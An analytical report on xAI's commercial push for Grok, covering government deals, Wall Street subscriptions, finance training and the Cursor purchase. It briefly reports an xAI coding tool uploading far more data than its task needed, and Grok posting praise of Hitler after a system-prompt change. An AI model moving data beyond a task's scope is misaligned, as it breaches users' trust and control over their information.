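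Starlink's use of Grok is good evidence that the model can do the work at this scale, but much weaker evidence that another company would get the same results, because xAI developed the voice model in close collaboration with Starlink and tested a later version on Starlink's calls. A bank or an airline would start with a model that had much less exposure to its kind of call. Staff also move between the two businesses, giving Starlink a sort of access that few outside clients could expect. In June 2026 a Starlink engineer took over the xAI team whose hundreds of experts help train Grok, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026).

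Starlink can also trust xAI with its data more easily than an outside client can, because both are part of SpaceX. Axios reported that when a researcher tested xAI's coding tool in July, it uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. If something similar happened with Starlink's records, the data would at least stay within SpaceX. A bank might have to tell regulators and customers that customer information had gone to another company.

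Neither deployment shows that xAI can win business against competitors. xAI's own support desk is especially weak evidence, because the company was very unlikely to run it on a rival's product while trying to sell Grok Bot.

There is little evidence from outside the group. xAI's sales page, *AI-powered customer support*, advertises first responses that are 60% faster and three times as many tickets per agent, but names no client for either figure. When xAI opened Grok Bot to large companies in September, it named Legora, Supermicro and ServiceTitan as customers, but its examples covered sales, recruiting, marketing, finance and engineering, not support. The prospective clients xAI's engineers were visiting in March had even less evidence, because Starlink's AI phone line had not yet opened.

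## Engineers and near-free access for US government agencies

The US government was by far the biggest customer xAI was trying to win outside Musk's own companies, and xAI offered it engineers before offering them to Shift4. In September 2025, six months before Bloomberg reported on the client visits, xAI promised help from its engineers to federal agencies that adopted Grok, and charged them almost nothing for access.

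### Grok for 42 cents

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for other federal agencies. On 25 September 2025, GSA (2025) announced that each agency could have Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast for $0.42 in total until March 2027, however many people work there. Agencies had previously paid $25.67 per person when buying 501 to 750 licenses, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA announces deal with Musk's xAI for heavily discounted access*, so 600 licenses would have cost $15,402.

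xAI also committed "dedicated engineers" to help agencies fit Grok into their work, along with introductory training. Ross Nordeen, one of xAI's founders, said the company would work "hand in glove" with the government and try to "deeply understand" its needs. That sounds a lot like forward deployed engineering, but GSA didn't announce how many engineers there would be, how long an agency could keep them or whether they would work on site.

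The fee doesn't pay for the engineers, since 100 agencies would bring xAI only $42. xAI could hope to earn the money back later, because the agreement lets agencies upgrade to enterprise subscriptions with more features, higher usage limits and the security approvals that sensitive work requires. Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) says technology companies typically use near-zero pricing to draw agencies into more expensive contracts. By December 2026 the offer had less than four months left, so any agency that depended on Grok would soon need to know the next price.

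xAI's rivals were nearly as cheap. OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency, as GSA (2025) had announced that August. Anthropic charged about the same and Meta charged nothing, according to SlashGear's *US Government Signs Deal To Use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. GSA called xAI's price the lowest to date, which is true only if Meta's offer doesn't count. In any case, no agency was going to pick a chatbot to save 58 cents. The 18-month term was a more useful advantage. GSA kept these deals short so that no single model would dominate, Fortune (2025) reported, but it gave xAI the longest one.

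### Few agencies used it

Grok had political help as well as a low price. Reuters reported that Musk's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), promoted Grok inside the government and told Department of Homeland Security officials to use it before the department had approved it.

The results were poor. Reuters found more than 400 entries that named a supplier in the government's 2025 inventory of AI uses. Only three involved xAI, while 234 relied on OpenAI's technology, 33 on Google's and 26 on Anthropic's.

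The comparison is a bit unfair to xAI. Agencies had only about three months of 2025 to take up the 42-cent offer, and many left the supplier's name blank on the forms. OpenAI's total also includes Microsoft Copilot, which is easy to adopt for agencies that already use Microsoft's office software. Claude is a better comparison because it came through the same GSA programme at a similar price, and it still had nearly nine times as many uses as Grok. Reuters' count may also be slightly low, though a few more uses would hardly change the result. Besides three entries for small trials at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Election Assistance Commission, Reuters describes staff at two other agencies using Grok for first drafts and social media posts.

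In April 2026 xAI lost a bid to build a Grok-based product for the Department of Veterans Affairs. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the chatbot hadn't met the department's requirements. The Department of Agriculture was sponsoring Grok for FedRAMP High, a security approval for sensitive government work, but three of the department's IT staff didn't know of anyone there using Grok.

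Nobody has reported how many agencies the engineers helped, so it is too early to conclude that they failed. At Shift4, xAI's team started with a problem the client wanted to solve, and the contract came later. GSA's agreement instead promised engineers to "participating agencies", so an agency apparently had to choose Grok first. Even at 42 cents, an official who already had Copilot and no particular problem in mind had little reason to do that.

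Low use by federal agencies may put off some corporate buyers. Vineet Jain, who runs the business software company Egnyte, told Reuters that the low numbers suggested Grok lacked the security that agencies need, and that this would be "a red flag" for some companies. But low use is weak evidence of poor security. Agencies may have stayed with tools they knew, and three months later the Pentagon cleared Grok for sensitive unclassified data.

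### A $200 million ceiling

The Pentagon became an xAI customer before the GSA deal. On 14 July 2025, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI agents for military and office work, "each with a $200M ceiling" (CDAO, 2025).

A ceiling is the most the Pentagon can spend under a contract. It commits money in smaller amounts as it orders work and may never reach the limit. When OpenAI won its contract in June, the Pentagon committed just under $2 million of the $200 million ceiling, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. There seems to be no public figure for what it committed or paid to xAI. Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025) pointed out that the Pentagon might not use all its options on any of the four contracts, so it would be a mistake to count $200 million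 as revenue for xAI.

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, suspected that Musk's government position had helped xAI win the contract. Until shortly before the award, he had been a special government employee with access to sensitive contracting data. In a September 2025 letter, she asked the Pentagon whether officials had discussed the contract with him during that time. She cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said that xAI's inclusion "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok"*, 2025).

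However, the Pentagon gave three rivals the same contract ceiling, so it wasn't choosing xAI over them. Musk had also fallen out with President Trump by July, which makes a personal favor from Trump less likely, though lower-level officials could still have helped. Judged by timing alone, the GSA deal looks more suspicious. The Washington Examiner noted that it came days after the two men shook hands in public for the first time since their falling-out.

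### Grok's late arrival on GenAI.mil

Staff at the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, use commercial AI models through the website GenAI.mil. The site opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon agreed that month to add Grok. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would go live "later this month", according to Air University, but it did not go live until 31 August.

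Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT arrived on the same day as Grok. Officials had promised both models in December, so the delay may have had more to do with the platform or the security checks than with Grok itself. Both now have clearance at Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive data that isn't classified.

The Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI* presented X as a selling point of the original plan, saying staff would get "real-time global insights from the X platform" and with them "a decisive information advantage". When Grok finally launched, the department listed reasoning modes, customizable workspaces and reusable "playbooks", and suggested uses such as market research and managing supplies, but didn't mention X. The feature may be included, but the Pentagon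 was no longer presenting it as a reason to use Grok.

GenAI.mil has a large number of users, but it is easy to overstate Grok's share of them. The May figure comes from PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*, and the September figure comes from Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

| Date | People | What the number counts | Grok available? |
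|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over 3 million | Staff who could get access | No |
| May 2026 | 1.3 million | Staff who had used the site | No |
| 31 August 2026 | Over 1.7 million | Staff who had joined since it opened | From that day |
| September 2026 | Over 2 million | Users in a single week | Yes |

Roughly 300,000 people must have joined in the weeks after ChatGPT and Grok arrived. Many may have come for ChatGPT, which is much better known, but none of these figures is broken down by model. The only evidence of staff preferences predates the launch. In May a Pentagon source told Reuters that many staff preferred competitors' tools. The source said people at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used Gemini for engineering analysis and Claude for coding, writing and research, and generally didn't use Grok because it was "just not the best model out there". This is one person's account,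 but it is consistent with the civilian inventory.

Claude would probably have been on GenAI.mil too if not for Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose. In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to remove its products. A federal judge ruled in August that this was illegal, Vincent reported. xAI therefore had one fewer competitor at the Pentagon for several months, for reasons unrelated to its engineers or the quality of Grok. Offering engineers didn't set xAI apart there either, since OpenAI has also committed forward deployed engineers with security clearances.

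### What xAI could do with agencies' data

Government work might have been worth doing at a loss if xAI could learn from agencies' data. The Information's source said in May 2025 that xAI's plan included building models with that data and selling those models to government.

Suppose an agency has 100,000 old benefit appeals, each with the decision and the reasons for it. A model trained on these might become very good at drafting decisions, and xAI could sell it to other agencies with similar appeals. The first agency would have given away the data that contributed most to the model's value. Rivals without the files would struggle to match the model, so the government would find it harder to change supplier. Warren raised this last problem in her letter and said there was no indication that the Pentagon contract limited how Musk could collect and use data.

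The full contracts don't appear to be public, so it isn't clear whether she was right. GSA's announcement and the Pentagon's two announcements about Grok don't mention training on agency data. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that data in the Pentagon's version of ChatGPT stays inside its own environment and that OpenAI doesn't train on it. Grok may well come with the same promise. Grok's Impact Level 5 clearance covers how securely a system stores and processes data, not what the supplier may do with it.

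An April 2025 purchasing memo from the White House budget office tells civilian agencies to forbid suppliers from training commercial models on non-public data without the agency's explicit consent. The memo covers purchases that began in about October 2025 or later, and GSA announced the xAI deal in the last week of September, so the memo may not apply to it. An agency would need to check its own order to confirm whether it includes this protection.

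Even under a strict ban on training, xAI would still have what its engineers had learned about benefit appeals, such as which databases are hard to connect and what the lawyers will object to. It could use that knowledge at the next agency without keeping any records.

### Hitler, sexual images and the buyers' response

After an update on 7 July 2025, Grok began praising Adolf Hitler in replies on X. It called itself "MechaHitler" and recommended a second Holocaust to neo-Nazi accounts, according to Warren's office. xAI apologised, and the Pentagon announced its contract with the company days later, as The Standard's *Pentagon inks contracts for Musks xAI competitors* noted.

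Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute traced the posts to a change in the system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before a conversation begins. This is worrying for a buyer because an agency could test Grok carefully in June and get a quite different chatbot in July, even if no one had retrained the model. Khlaaf argued that the military needs independent testing of such systems before relying on them. A buyer would also want to control when updates arrive and to test the system again after each one.

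More than 30 advocacy groups asked the White House budget office to act, Datamation reported. They argued that using Grok went against the administration's own efforts to keep "ideological bias" out of AI models. A GSA official replied that the agency was "continuously monitoring and conducting safety benchmarks" and had tried to find the root cause of Grok's problems. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have publicly answered Warren's questions. She had asked for a reply by 24 September, and GSA announced its deal with xAI the next day.

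That deal is the only purchase that the Hitler posts may have delayed. FedScoop wrote that it followed "reported delays in the wake of company controversies". If the posts did cause the delay, they did xAI little harm. xAI was the last of the leading AI companies to join GSA's programme, but it joined only seven weeks after OpenAI and got a longer term than any of the others.

The second episode seems to have hurt xAI even less in Washington. Around the start of 2026, people on X used Grok to turn photos of real women, and in some cases children, into sexual images without their consent. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and xAI restricted its image editing. In January, Hegseth announced that Grok was coming to GenAI.mil and thanked Musk and his "incredible team". In May, the Pentagon named xAI as one of seven companies whose AI it would use on classified networks.

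No agency appears to have publicly cancelled a Grok purchase over either episode. The lost bid at Veterans Affairs is the closest thing to a rejection, but Reuters' source didn't specify which requirements Grok had failed to meet, so the loss may have had nothing to do with safety. Officials who distrusted Grok after reading about the Hitler posts could also have chosen ChatGPT, which was available for a dollar, without ever buying Grok.

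## Wall Street firms that bought Grok before the SpaceX share sale

Wall Street firms paid for Grok, some of them reportedly tens of millions of dollars a year, but their staff don't seem to have used it much. Few federal agencies used it either, though they could have it for almost nothing.

On 13 May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the bank Morgan Stanley and two investment firms, Apollo Global Management and Valor Equity Partners, were using Grok. Apollo and Morgan Stanley also had software from other AI companies. According to Bloomberg's anonymous sources, xAI had recruited firms with ties to Musk's businesses to test the chatbot, as part of a push to raise revenue before SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Some banks had signed up, but financiers rarely used it.

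### Each firm's links to Musk

Valor has the closest links to SpaceX. Its founder and chief executive, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, filed with regulators before the share sale, lists 503 million shares held by Valor's funds and related entities. Those shares were 7.3% of SpaceX's Class A shares and worth about $68 billion at the sale price of $135 each.

Valor also leases computing equipment to an xAI subsidiary under three contracts totaling $20.2 billion. In the first four months of 2026, SpaceX's subsidiaries paid Valor $1.9 billion under these leases, far more than Valor might spend on Grok.

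Valor may not have been spending much on Grok. Companies going public in the United States have to disclose dealings worth more than $120,000 with a director's firm, and the filing's passage on Valor lists no payments for Grok. That would fit either a free trial or a small firm buying ordinary seats, since 100 seats at $30 a month cost $36,000 a year.

The same passage does list payments for data from X. The investment firm Valor paid X $1 million in 2024 to use its API and another $1 million in 2025, but it was buying that access a year or more before xAI launched its business plans.

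In January 2026, Apollo's funds led a $3.5 billion financing for a Valor fund that was buying $5.4 billion of data-centre equipment, including Nvidia chips, to lease to xAI (Apollo, 2026). The deal uses a "triple net" lease, under which the tenant normally pays for upkeep, insurance and taxes on top of the rent. Apollo therefore has an interest in xAI paying its bills, but a few hundred Grok licenses would make no real difference to xAI's ability to do so. Goodwill seems a more likely motive for buying them, because whoever finances xAI's next data centre could earn far more than the licenses cost.

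Morgan Stanley was one of the lead banks on the SpaceX share sale. It also had a connection to xAI through Anthony Armstrong, a former Morgan Stanley executive who helped Musk buy Twitter, now X, for $44 billion. Musk made him xAI's finance chief in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Names Ex-Morgan Stanley Banker CFO of xAI, FT Says* (2025).

Apollo and Morgan Stanley depended little on Musk, though. Together with Blackstone, they led a $35 billion financing for AI chips involving Broadcom and Anthropic, according to *Apollo Muscles In on Wall Street's Turf With $300 Billion of Loans* (Benitez, 2026). Firms of this size do business with most of the big AI companies, so xAI would have had trouble finding a large Wall Street client with no link to Musk. Valor, by contrast, depends heavily on his companies.

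### Grok as a condition of working on the share sale

On 3 April 2026 the New York Times reported that Musk was requiring banks and other advisers on SpaceX's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, to buy subscriptions to Grok. Some banks had agreed to spend tens of millions of dollars a year and had begun integrating Grok into their IT systems, according to a Reuters summary of the story, *Musk asks SpaceX IPO banks to buy Grok AI subscriptions, NYT reports* (Mishra, 2026). The demand also applied to lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *xAI Pursues Finance Sector Growth Before SpaceX IPO*. Musk also wanted the banks to advertise on X, according to MediaPost's *Musk Said To Demand SpaceX IPO Investors Buy Grok Subs*, which says the Times spoke to four unnamed sources.

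Nobody involved confirmed or denied this to Reuters. Musk and SpaceX didn't respond. Of the sale's five lead banks, JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Bank of America declined to comment, and Morgan Stanley didn't immediately reply. Musk was promoting Grok at the time, and posted about its latest update 18 times on the day the story came out, according to TechSpot (2026).

The banks had a lot to gain from staying on the deal. Musk hired 23 banks and brokerages to sell the shares, and Hirsch reported in *Wall Street goes gaga for Elon Musk's SpaceX* (New York Times, June) that they stood to collect more than $500 million in fees. SpaceX's filing roughly supports the figure. The company offered 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, or $75 billion in total, but expected to raise $74.4 billion. The $600 million difference is probably fees and other costs.

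If the firms had split $500 million equally, each would have received about $22 million. For a minor firm on the list, spending tens of millions of dollars a year on Grok would have used up its entire fee. A lead bank normally gets a much larger share. If it earned $60 million and spent $20 million on a year of Grok, it would still have $40 million of its fee left, along with a part in the largest share sale ever and a better chance of working on Musk's next deal. The subscription is in effect a discount on the bank's fee, and the bank could rationally agree to it even if nobody there ever used Grok.

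The money would have mattered more to xAI. Five banks paying $20 million each would bring in $100 million a year, about a fifth of the 2025 revenue Techzine gives for xAI. SpaceX was also about to ask investors to value its AI business, so it was a good time to have well-known clients.

The sums were also much larger than in December 2025, when The Information found that Morgan Stanley and other large clients were running small tests worth single-digit millions of dollars at most. The IPO is a simpler explanation for tenfold growth in four months than very successful tests, particularly since Bloomberg reported in May that financiers were barely using the product.

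The reported condition explains a large contract in April better than it explains Morgan Stanley's small first purchase in December, at least three and a half months before the Times reported any condition. The bank may have wanted to compare Grok with its other models, since large banks can afford to test almost everything. It may also have already been thinking about its relationship with Musk.

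### Paying for Grok, testing it and using it

Suppose a bank buys 10,000 chatbot seats because it wants to work on the supplier's IPO. At $30 per seat a month, it pays $3.6 million a year, but only about 300 employees use the chatbot in a typical week, mostly out of curiosity. A second bank, which has no other business with the supplier, buys 500 seats for $180,000 a year, and 400 of its analysts use them every day. The first bank brings in 20 times as much revenue, but the second is much better evidence that the product is good, and it will probably buy more seats next year than the first.

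A signed subscription shows only that someone with a budget agreed to pay. Their reason could be the product, the price, a wider business relationship, or fear of missing out.

A pilot can tell an outsider more, but only if the client really compares the product with its rivals and is willing to reject it. Apollo and Morgan Stanley had access to rival models, so they could have made that comparison. It isn't public whether either firm gave Grok and its rivals the same tasks, or what the results were if they did. A pilot can also run for a long time because neither the supplier nor the client wants to end it.

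Daily use is the strongest evidence of the three, because busy people don't usually keep using a tool that wastes their time. But managers can order staff to use a tool, and a login doesn't show that the answer was useful. The most convincing evidence would be staff repeatedly choosing Grok when they have other models available. Bloomberg's finding that Grok was rarely used is therefore quite damaging, at least for the spring of 2026.

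Shift4 also had ties to Musk, and by March it was using Grok every day. xAI's engineers had spent time at Shift4 working on a particular problem, but there seem to be no reports of them doing the same at Apollo, Morgan Stanley or Valor, although somebody must have connected Grok to the banks' systems. This fits the idea that ties to Musk can get a contract signed, but whether a company then uses Grok depends on someone adapting it to the company's work.

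I wouldn't put too much weight on the comparison. Shift4's chief executive was speaking on the record about his own decision, while the account of low use on Wall Street came from anonymous sources. Shift4 also used Grok mainly to sort text, which software can do every day without any employee choosing to open a chatbot. And Grok may have been worse at finance than at reading complaints.

### Bankers hired to train Grok

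xAI evidently thought Grok needed to improve at finance. In March 2026 it was advertising for bankers, portfolio managers, traders and credit analysts to join the teams that train the model, according to Arroyo, in *Musk's xAI hiring credit experts, bankers to teach Grok finance*, a Bloomberg story that appeared four days before the one about Shift4. The pay was up to $100 an hour, according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk Is Poaching Wall Street Talent for Grok*.

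xAI calls these people AI tutors. They feed data into Grok and correct its responses, and xAI uses their work to train the model. Unlike a visiting engineer's work for a single client, this is meant to improve the model for everyone who uses it.

Much of the hiring was for credit markets, the business of lending to companies and trading their debts. The job postings covered leveraged loan syndication, in which a bank arranges a loan for a heavily indebted company, then sells pieces of the loan to other lenders. They also covered distressed investing, which means buying the debts of companies that may not be able to pay, and collateralised loan obligations, the pools into which investors often bundle leveraged loans. Each pool is divided into layers, and the bottom layer takes the first losses.

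A general chatbot could struggle here, for example by missing a definition in a loan agreement. Suppose a company owes $500 million, and its agreement forbids it from owing more than five times its annual earnings. It reports earnings of $95 million. If Grok divides the debt by reported earnings, it gets 5.3 and warns that the company has broken the agreement. But a definition 80 pages earlier lets the company add back $10 million it spent on closing a factory, which raises earnings to $105 million and brings the ratio down to 4.8, within the limit. A fund that acted on Grok's answer might sell a good loan at a loss.

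An experienced credit analyst would look for that definition first. As a tutor, the analyst could mark Grok's answer wrong, write the correct one and explain where to look. Thousands of examples like this might teach the model to check definitions in agreements it has never seen. If each example took three hours at $100 an hour, 10,000 would cost $3 million, much less than a single bank was reportedly willing to spend on Grok in a year.

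Posts on X can't replace this, because people post plenty about share prices on social media but rarely share private loan agreements or the reasoning of the analysts who read them. Arroyo notes that Grok relies heavily on data from X, and that Diego Pasini, the head of the tutors, told staff that training data was one of the company's bottlenecks.

The timing helps explain the low use. In May, xAI was still training Grok to read documents and Excel spreadsheets and to build financial models, according to PYMNTS. These are basic tasks for a junior banker, so banks had apparently signed up for a product not yet ready for much of their work. OpenAI and Anthropic already had tools for financial analysts.

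### What finance staff need from a model

OpenAI's later product for banks gives a fair idea of the competition xAI faced. In September 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for financial firms (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI courts Wall Street with ChatGPT for financial services*, Fortune). Banks can connect it to data they already pay for from companies such as Bloomberg and FactSet, and it includes some data of its own. Current data matters because a valuation based on last year's debt figure is useless however well the model reasons. The product also gives detailed citations so an analyst can check a number before it goes to a client.

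Colleagues need to be able to edit the output. For an acquisition, the product can compare the target with similar companies, test how revenue growth affects the target's value, and turn the analysis into an editable model or a presentation in the bank's template. If a manager wants to see growth of 3% instead of 5%, the valuation should change when someone edits that one cell. It won't if a chatbot has typed the final number into the spreadsheet instead of a formula, even though the page may look fine.

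Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told reporters that "what looks good in a demo" differed from "a usable output", and that OpenAI relied on experts to produce the latter. xAI's tutors are meant to supply the same kind of expertise. But OpenAI's team also worked directly with two of the firms it hoped to sell to, and presumably learned things from them that job applicants could not have told it, such as which template every presentation has to use.

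Confidentiality is harder for a bank than for most companies because a bank has to keep some secrets from its own staff. The team advising on a takeover can't let the bank's traders find out about it. A chatbot that searches the whole company's files could cause serious legal trouble if it mentioned the deal to the wrong person, so the bank has to set up and test the access rules before many employees can use it. For this reason alone, staff may barely use a new model for months.

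xAI's pitch to finance firms seems to have had less to do with these needs. According to PYMNTS, it presented Grok as a way to gather internal information for performance reviews and to use data from X. A trader might well want to know about a factory fire from X before it reaches the newspapers. A banker preparing a loan or a merger would get little from it, and performance reviews are a task for any large company. xAI was also trying to sell finance firms access to its computing capacity, which some of them could want without having any interest in Grok.

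### Since the June listing

SpaceX's shares began trading on 12 June at an offer price of $135, according to PitchBook's *Q2 2026 SpaceX Update* (2026). By then the banks had largely finished their work on the sale, so they had largely lost the most obvious reason to buy a chatbot they didn't need. There seem to be no public figures on whether Apollo, Morgan Stanley or Valor has used Grok more or less since then.

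The best clue isn't encouraging for xAI. Morgan Stanley and Evercore, a smaller investment advisory firm, were the two firms that helped OpenAI decide on the main features of its finance product. OpenAI announced the product three months after the listing and hopes it will be "the one product" that large banks ever need. Morgan Stanley had several suppliers all along, so it could still be using Grok, but a bank that puts its experts' time into designing a product probably expects to use it.

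But the same suspicion applies to OpenAI. In June the banks were already looking ahead to share sales by OpenAI and Anthropic, which Hirsch reported were expected within months. OpenAI might soon be choosing its banks, so Morgan Stanley had a reason to help it, just as it had with SpaceX.

xAI has kept working on finance, but its most visible release since the listing was for consumers. In September Grok Bot gained a feature that lets people link their bank, card and investment accounts and ask for help with spending and investments, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok Bot's Finance Integration Puts AI Inside Your Bank and Brokerage* (2026). That does nothing for an analyst with a loan agreement to read.

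The first test of the banks' subscriptions will probably come in spring 2027. A bank that signed around April 2026 on xAI's standard one-year terms would have to decide by about March whether to renew. If it cancels, that would be fairly clear evidence that it bought Grok to win work on the share sale. A renewal would be harder to interpret, because the bank might still be seeking work selling SpaceX's bonds and shares.

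## Claude's lead in coding and the purchase of Cursor

Shift4 doesn't seem to have explained publicly why it kept Claude for coding when it decided to replace ChatGPT with Grok, but the choice was ordinary at the time. Bratton writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Code Reigns Despite Rising Interest in Codex, Open-Source Models* that companies "moved en masse" to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between late 2025 and early 2026. xAI's engineers were working at Shift4 during the same months.

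### Why a company might use two suppliers

Two models can be about equally good overall but differ widely on a particular kind of work. Cursor's *Présentation de Grok 4.7* gives an example from September 2026. On a test of legal work, Grok 4.7 scored 19.6% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 6.7%. On long jobs in a computer terminal, where programmers type commands, Claude scored 57.9% and Grok 37.6%. A company with both lawyers and programmers could reasonably buy both models.

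Cursor also found that the cost of a single request to a coding agent differed by nearly nine times between model families, and it recommends using several suppliers. Cursor has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells access to several suppliers' models, but some companies do use more than one. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* quotes an executive at a finance company of about 2,000 people where Cursor and Claude's desktop app each had around 800 to 1,200 users. A manager at a software company of similar size said that changing the default model had cut costs by 30%.

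Coding tools are also harder to replace than a general chatbot. A coding agent works inside the programmer's editor or terminal, where it reads, changes and runs the company's code. Over time a team writes down its coding rules for the agent, decides which commands it may run without asking, and connects it to the list of known bugs. A team that switched suppliers would have to move all this to the new agent and check that it still worked. An employee who uses ChatGPT to summarise meetings has much less to move.

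Programmers can also test code quickly. If a model writes a program to convert a refund from dollars to euros, they can run it on 20 refunds with known answers and see within seconds whether it works. If a model predicts that a restaurant will leave Shift4 within three months, Shift4 may have to wait three months to find out. Code that passes its tests can still be slow or insecure. But programmers notice a weak model much sooner than most other staff, which makes it harder to sell them one through a friendly relationship between executives.

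Bloomberg reported on 22 April 2026 that xAI had spent months trying to persuade businesses to use Grok for coding, while some SpaceX engineers were slow to adopt it because rival tools were more effective. Some xAI staff used Claude and other alternatives, even though employees of Musk's own companies had the strongest reasons to use Grok. The report relied on anonymous sources, and its opening account didn't give numbers.

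### The $60 billion option

xAI's answer was to buy a company that programmers already used. Cursor is a code editor with AI built in, made by a San Francisco company called Anysphere. Its users can choose between models from several suppliers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which also sell coding agents of their own.

According to the prospectus for its share sale, SpaceX signed two linked agreements with Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, in April 2026. Under the first, SpaceX would give Anysphere computing capacity, and the two companies would work together to improve Grok and perhaps develop new models. The second gave SpaceX an option to buy Anysphere at a valuation of $60 billion.

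SpaceX would pay in its own shares if it bought Anysphere after going public. The number of shares would depend on their average closing price, weighted by trading volume, over the seven trading days before the deal closed. Anysphere's owners would get 300 million shares at $200 each or 400 million at $150, so a fall in SpaceX's share price before closing wouldn't reduce the value of what they received.

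SpaceX would also have owed Cursor $10 billion if it had ended the option, made up of a $1.5 billion termination fee and an $8.5 billion "deferred services fee". It would have owed the same if Cursor had ended the option because SpaceX had seriously broken the agreement. The fees equaled a sixth of the purchase price, so once SpaceX had signed, buying Cursor would cost only $50 billion more than not buying it.

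SpaceX agreed to go ahead with the purchase in June, days after its shares began trading. The shares had already risen from $135 to more than $200, which valued SpaceX at $2.64 trillion, according to Fortune (2026). At that valuation, $60 billion was only about 2.3% of the company's value. SpaceX wanted a coding agent that could compete with Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and similar products from Microsoft and Google.

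### What xAI hoped to learn from programmers

SpaceX also wanted access to Cursor's data, which it expected to improve Grok. It told investors that Cursor's users generate "valuable developer interaction data", including their requests, repeated attempts to get something right and software design decisions.

Suppose a programmer asks for a function that calculates refunds. The model's first version fails a test because it ignores foreign currencies. The programmer points this out, the second version passes, and the programmer accepts it. Cursor's record of the exchange contains a real problem, a bad answer, a correction, a good answer, and a test that only the good answer passes.

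xAI could turn this record into a training exercise. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that succeeded. The refund test can mark thousands of attempts automatically, whereas a credit analyst would have to read each answer about a loan agreement. xAI could do this only where the client's contract and privacy settings allowed it, and many companies would refuse to let a supplier train on their code.

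Posts on X contain very little of this kind of material, so the network that supposedly made xAI "unique" to Shift4 was not much help in coding. In *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026), PitchBook expected SpaceX to use Cursor's data and engineers to improve its "lagging Grok models", and called the price "rich but not irrational".

The purchase closed on 14 August. Cursor told its customers that SpaceX's computers would let it offer more capable models at lower cost. The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* pointed out that the announcement included no product commitment beyond Grok 4.6, a model released two days earlier.

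### Grok's progress from 4.5 to 4.7

Cursor's users had shown little interest in Grok before xAI and Cursor released any models together. Cursor told *The Pulse* that it had left Google's Gemini out of a report on its users' habits because they rarely chose it, and that they rarely used Grok either.

Grok 4.5 was a big improvement. xAI launched it on 8 July for coding and longer agentic tasks, according to Reuters' *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5 model for coding, agentic tasks* (2026). Techzine reported that Grok 4.5 scored 76 on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents when run in xAI's own coding tool. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also scored 76 in Codex, and Claude Fable 5 scored 77 in Claude Code.

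Grok 4.5 did less well on SWE-Bench Pro, which uses software engineering problems. It scored 64.7%, compared with 80.4% for Fable 5, according to the newsletter handyai, in *Model Drop*. Cursor withheld the result from its own test, CursorBench, because a copy of Cursor's code had accidentally gone into Grok's training data. That data might have included some of the test's answers, so a high score would have been weak evidence of Grok's coding ability.

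Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August. The Ruby on Rails project, which maintains a popular framework for building websites, tested it independently. Grok 4.6 completed 52 of 63 runs, just behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Claude Opus 5 completed 58 (Ruby on Rails, 2026). Rails had added Grok because its community asked for it more than any other model. Musk apparently wasn't satisfied. The Information headlined its account of his first address to Cursor's staff "Grok Is Falling Behind".

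xAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September. It started from a new, larger base model, and its reinforcement learning included harder problems, many of which take hours to complete. On DeepSWE, another software engineering test, it scored 71.0%, up from 65.2% for Grok 4.6 and 53% for Grok 4.5, though the three results may not all come from the same settings. Fable 5.1 scored 70.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7%, so on this test Grok had caught up.

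It had not caught up with Claude on CursorBench. The table shows some of the results Cursor listed in November for version 4.1 of the test. "Effort" is a setting that controls how much work a model puts into a task.

| Model | Effort | Score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | High | 63.7% | $6.54 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | High | 56.5% | $10.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 50.0% | $2.85 |
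| Grok 4.7 | High | 46.0% | $6.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 43.8% | $1.41 |
| Grok 4.6 | High | 41.3% | $4.28 |

xAI owns Cursor, so it had no obvious reason to design a test that Grok would lose. That makes Grok's position behind two Claude models more believable, though Cursor warns that small differences in score may not mean anything. At extra high effort Grok 4.7 reached 48.6%, still slightly below Opus 5.5, at $10.19 per task. It was the newest Grok model on the list, and xAI doesn't seem to have released a later one. SpaceX said in its prospectus that it was already training Grok 5.

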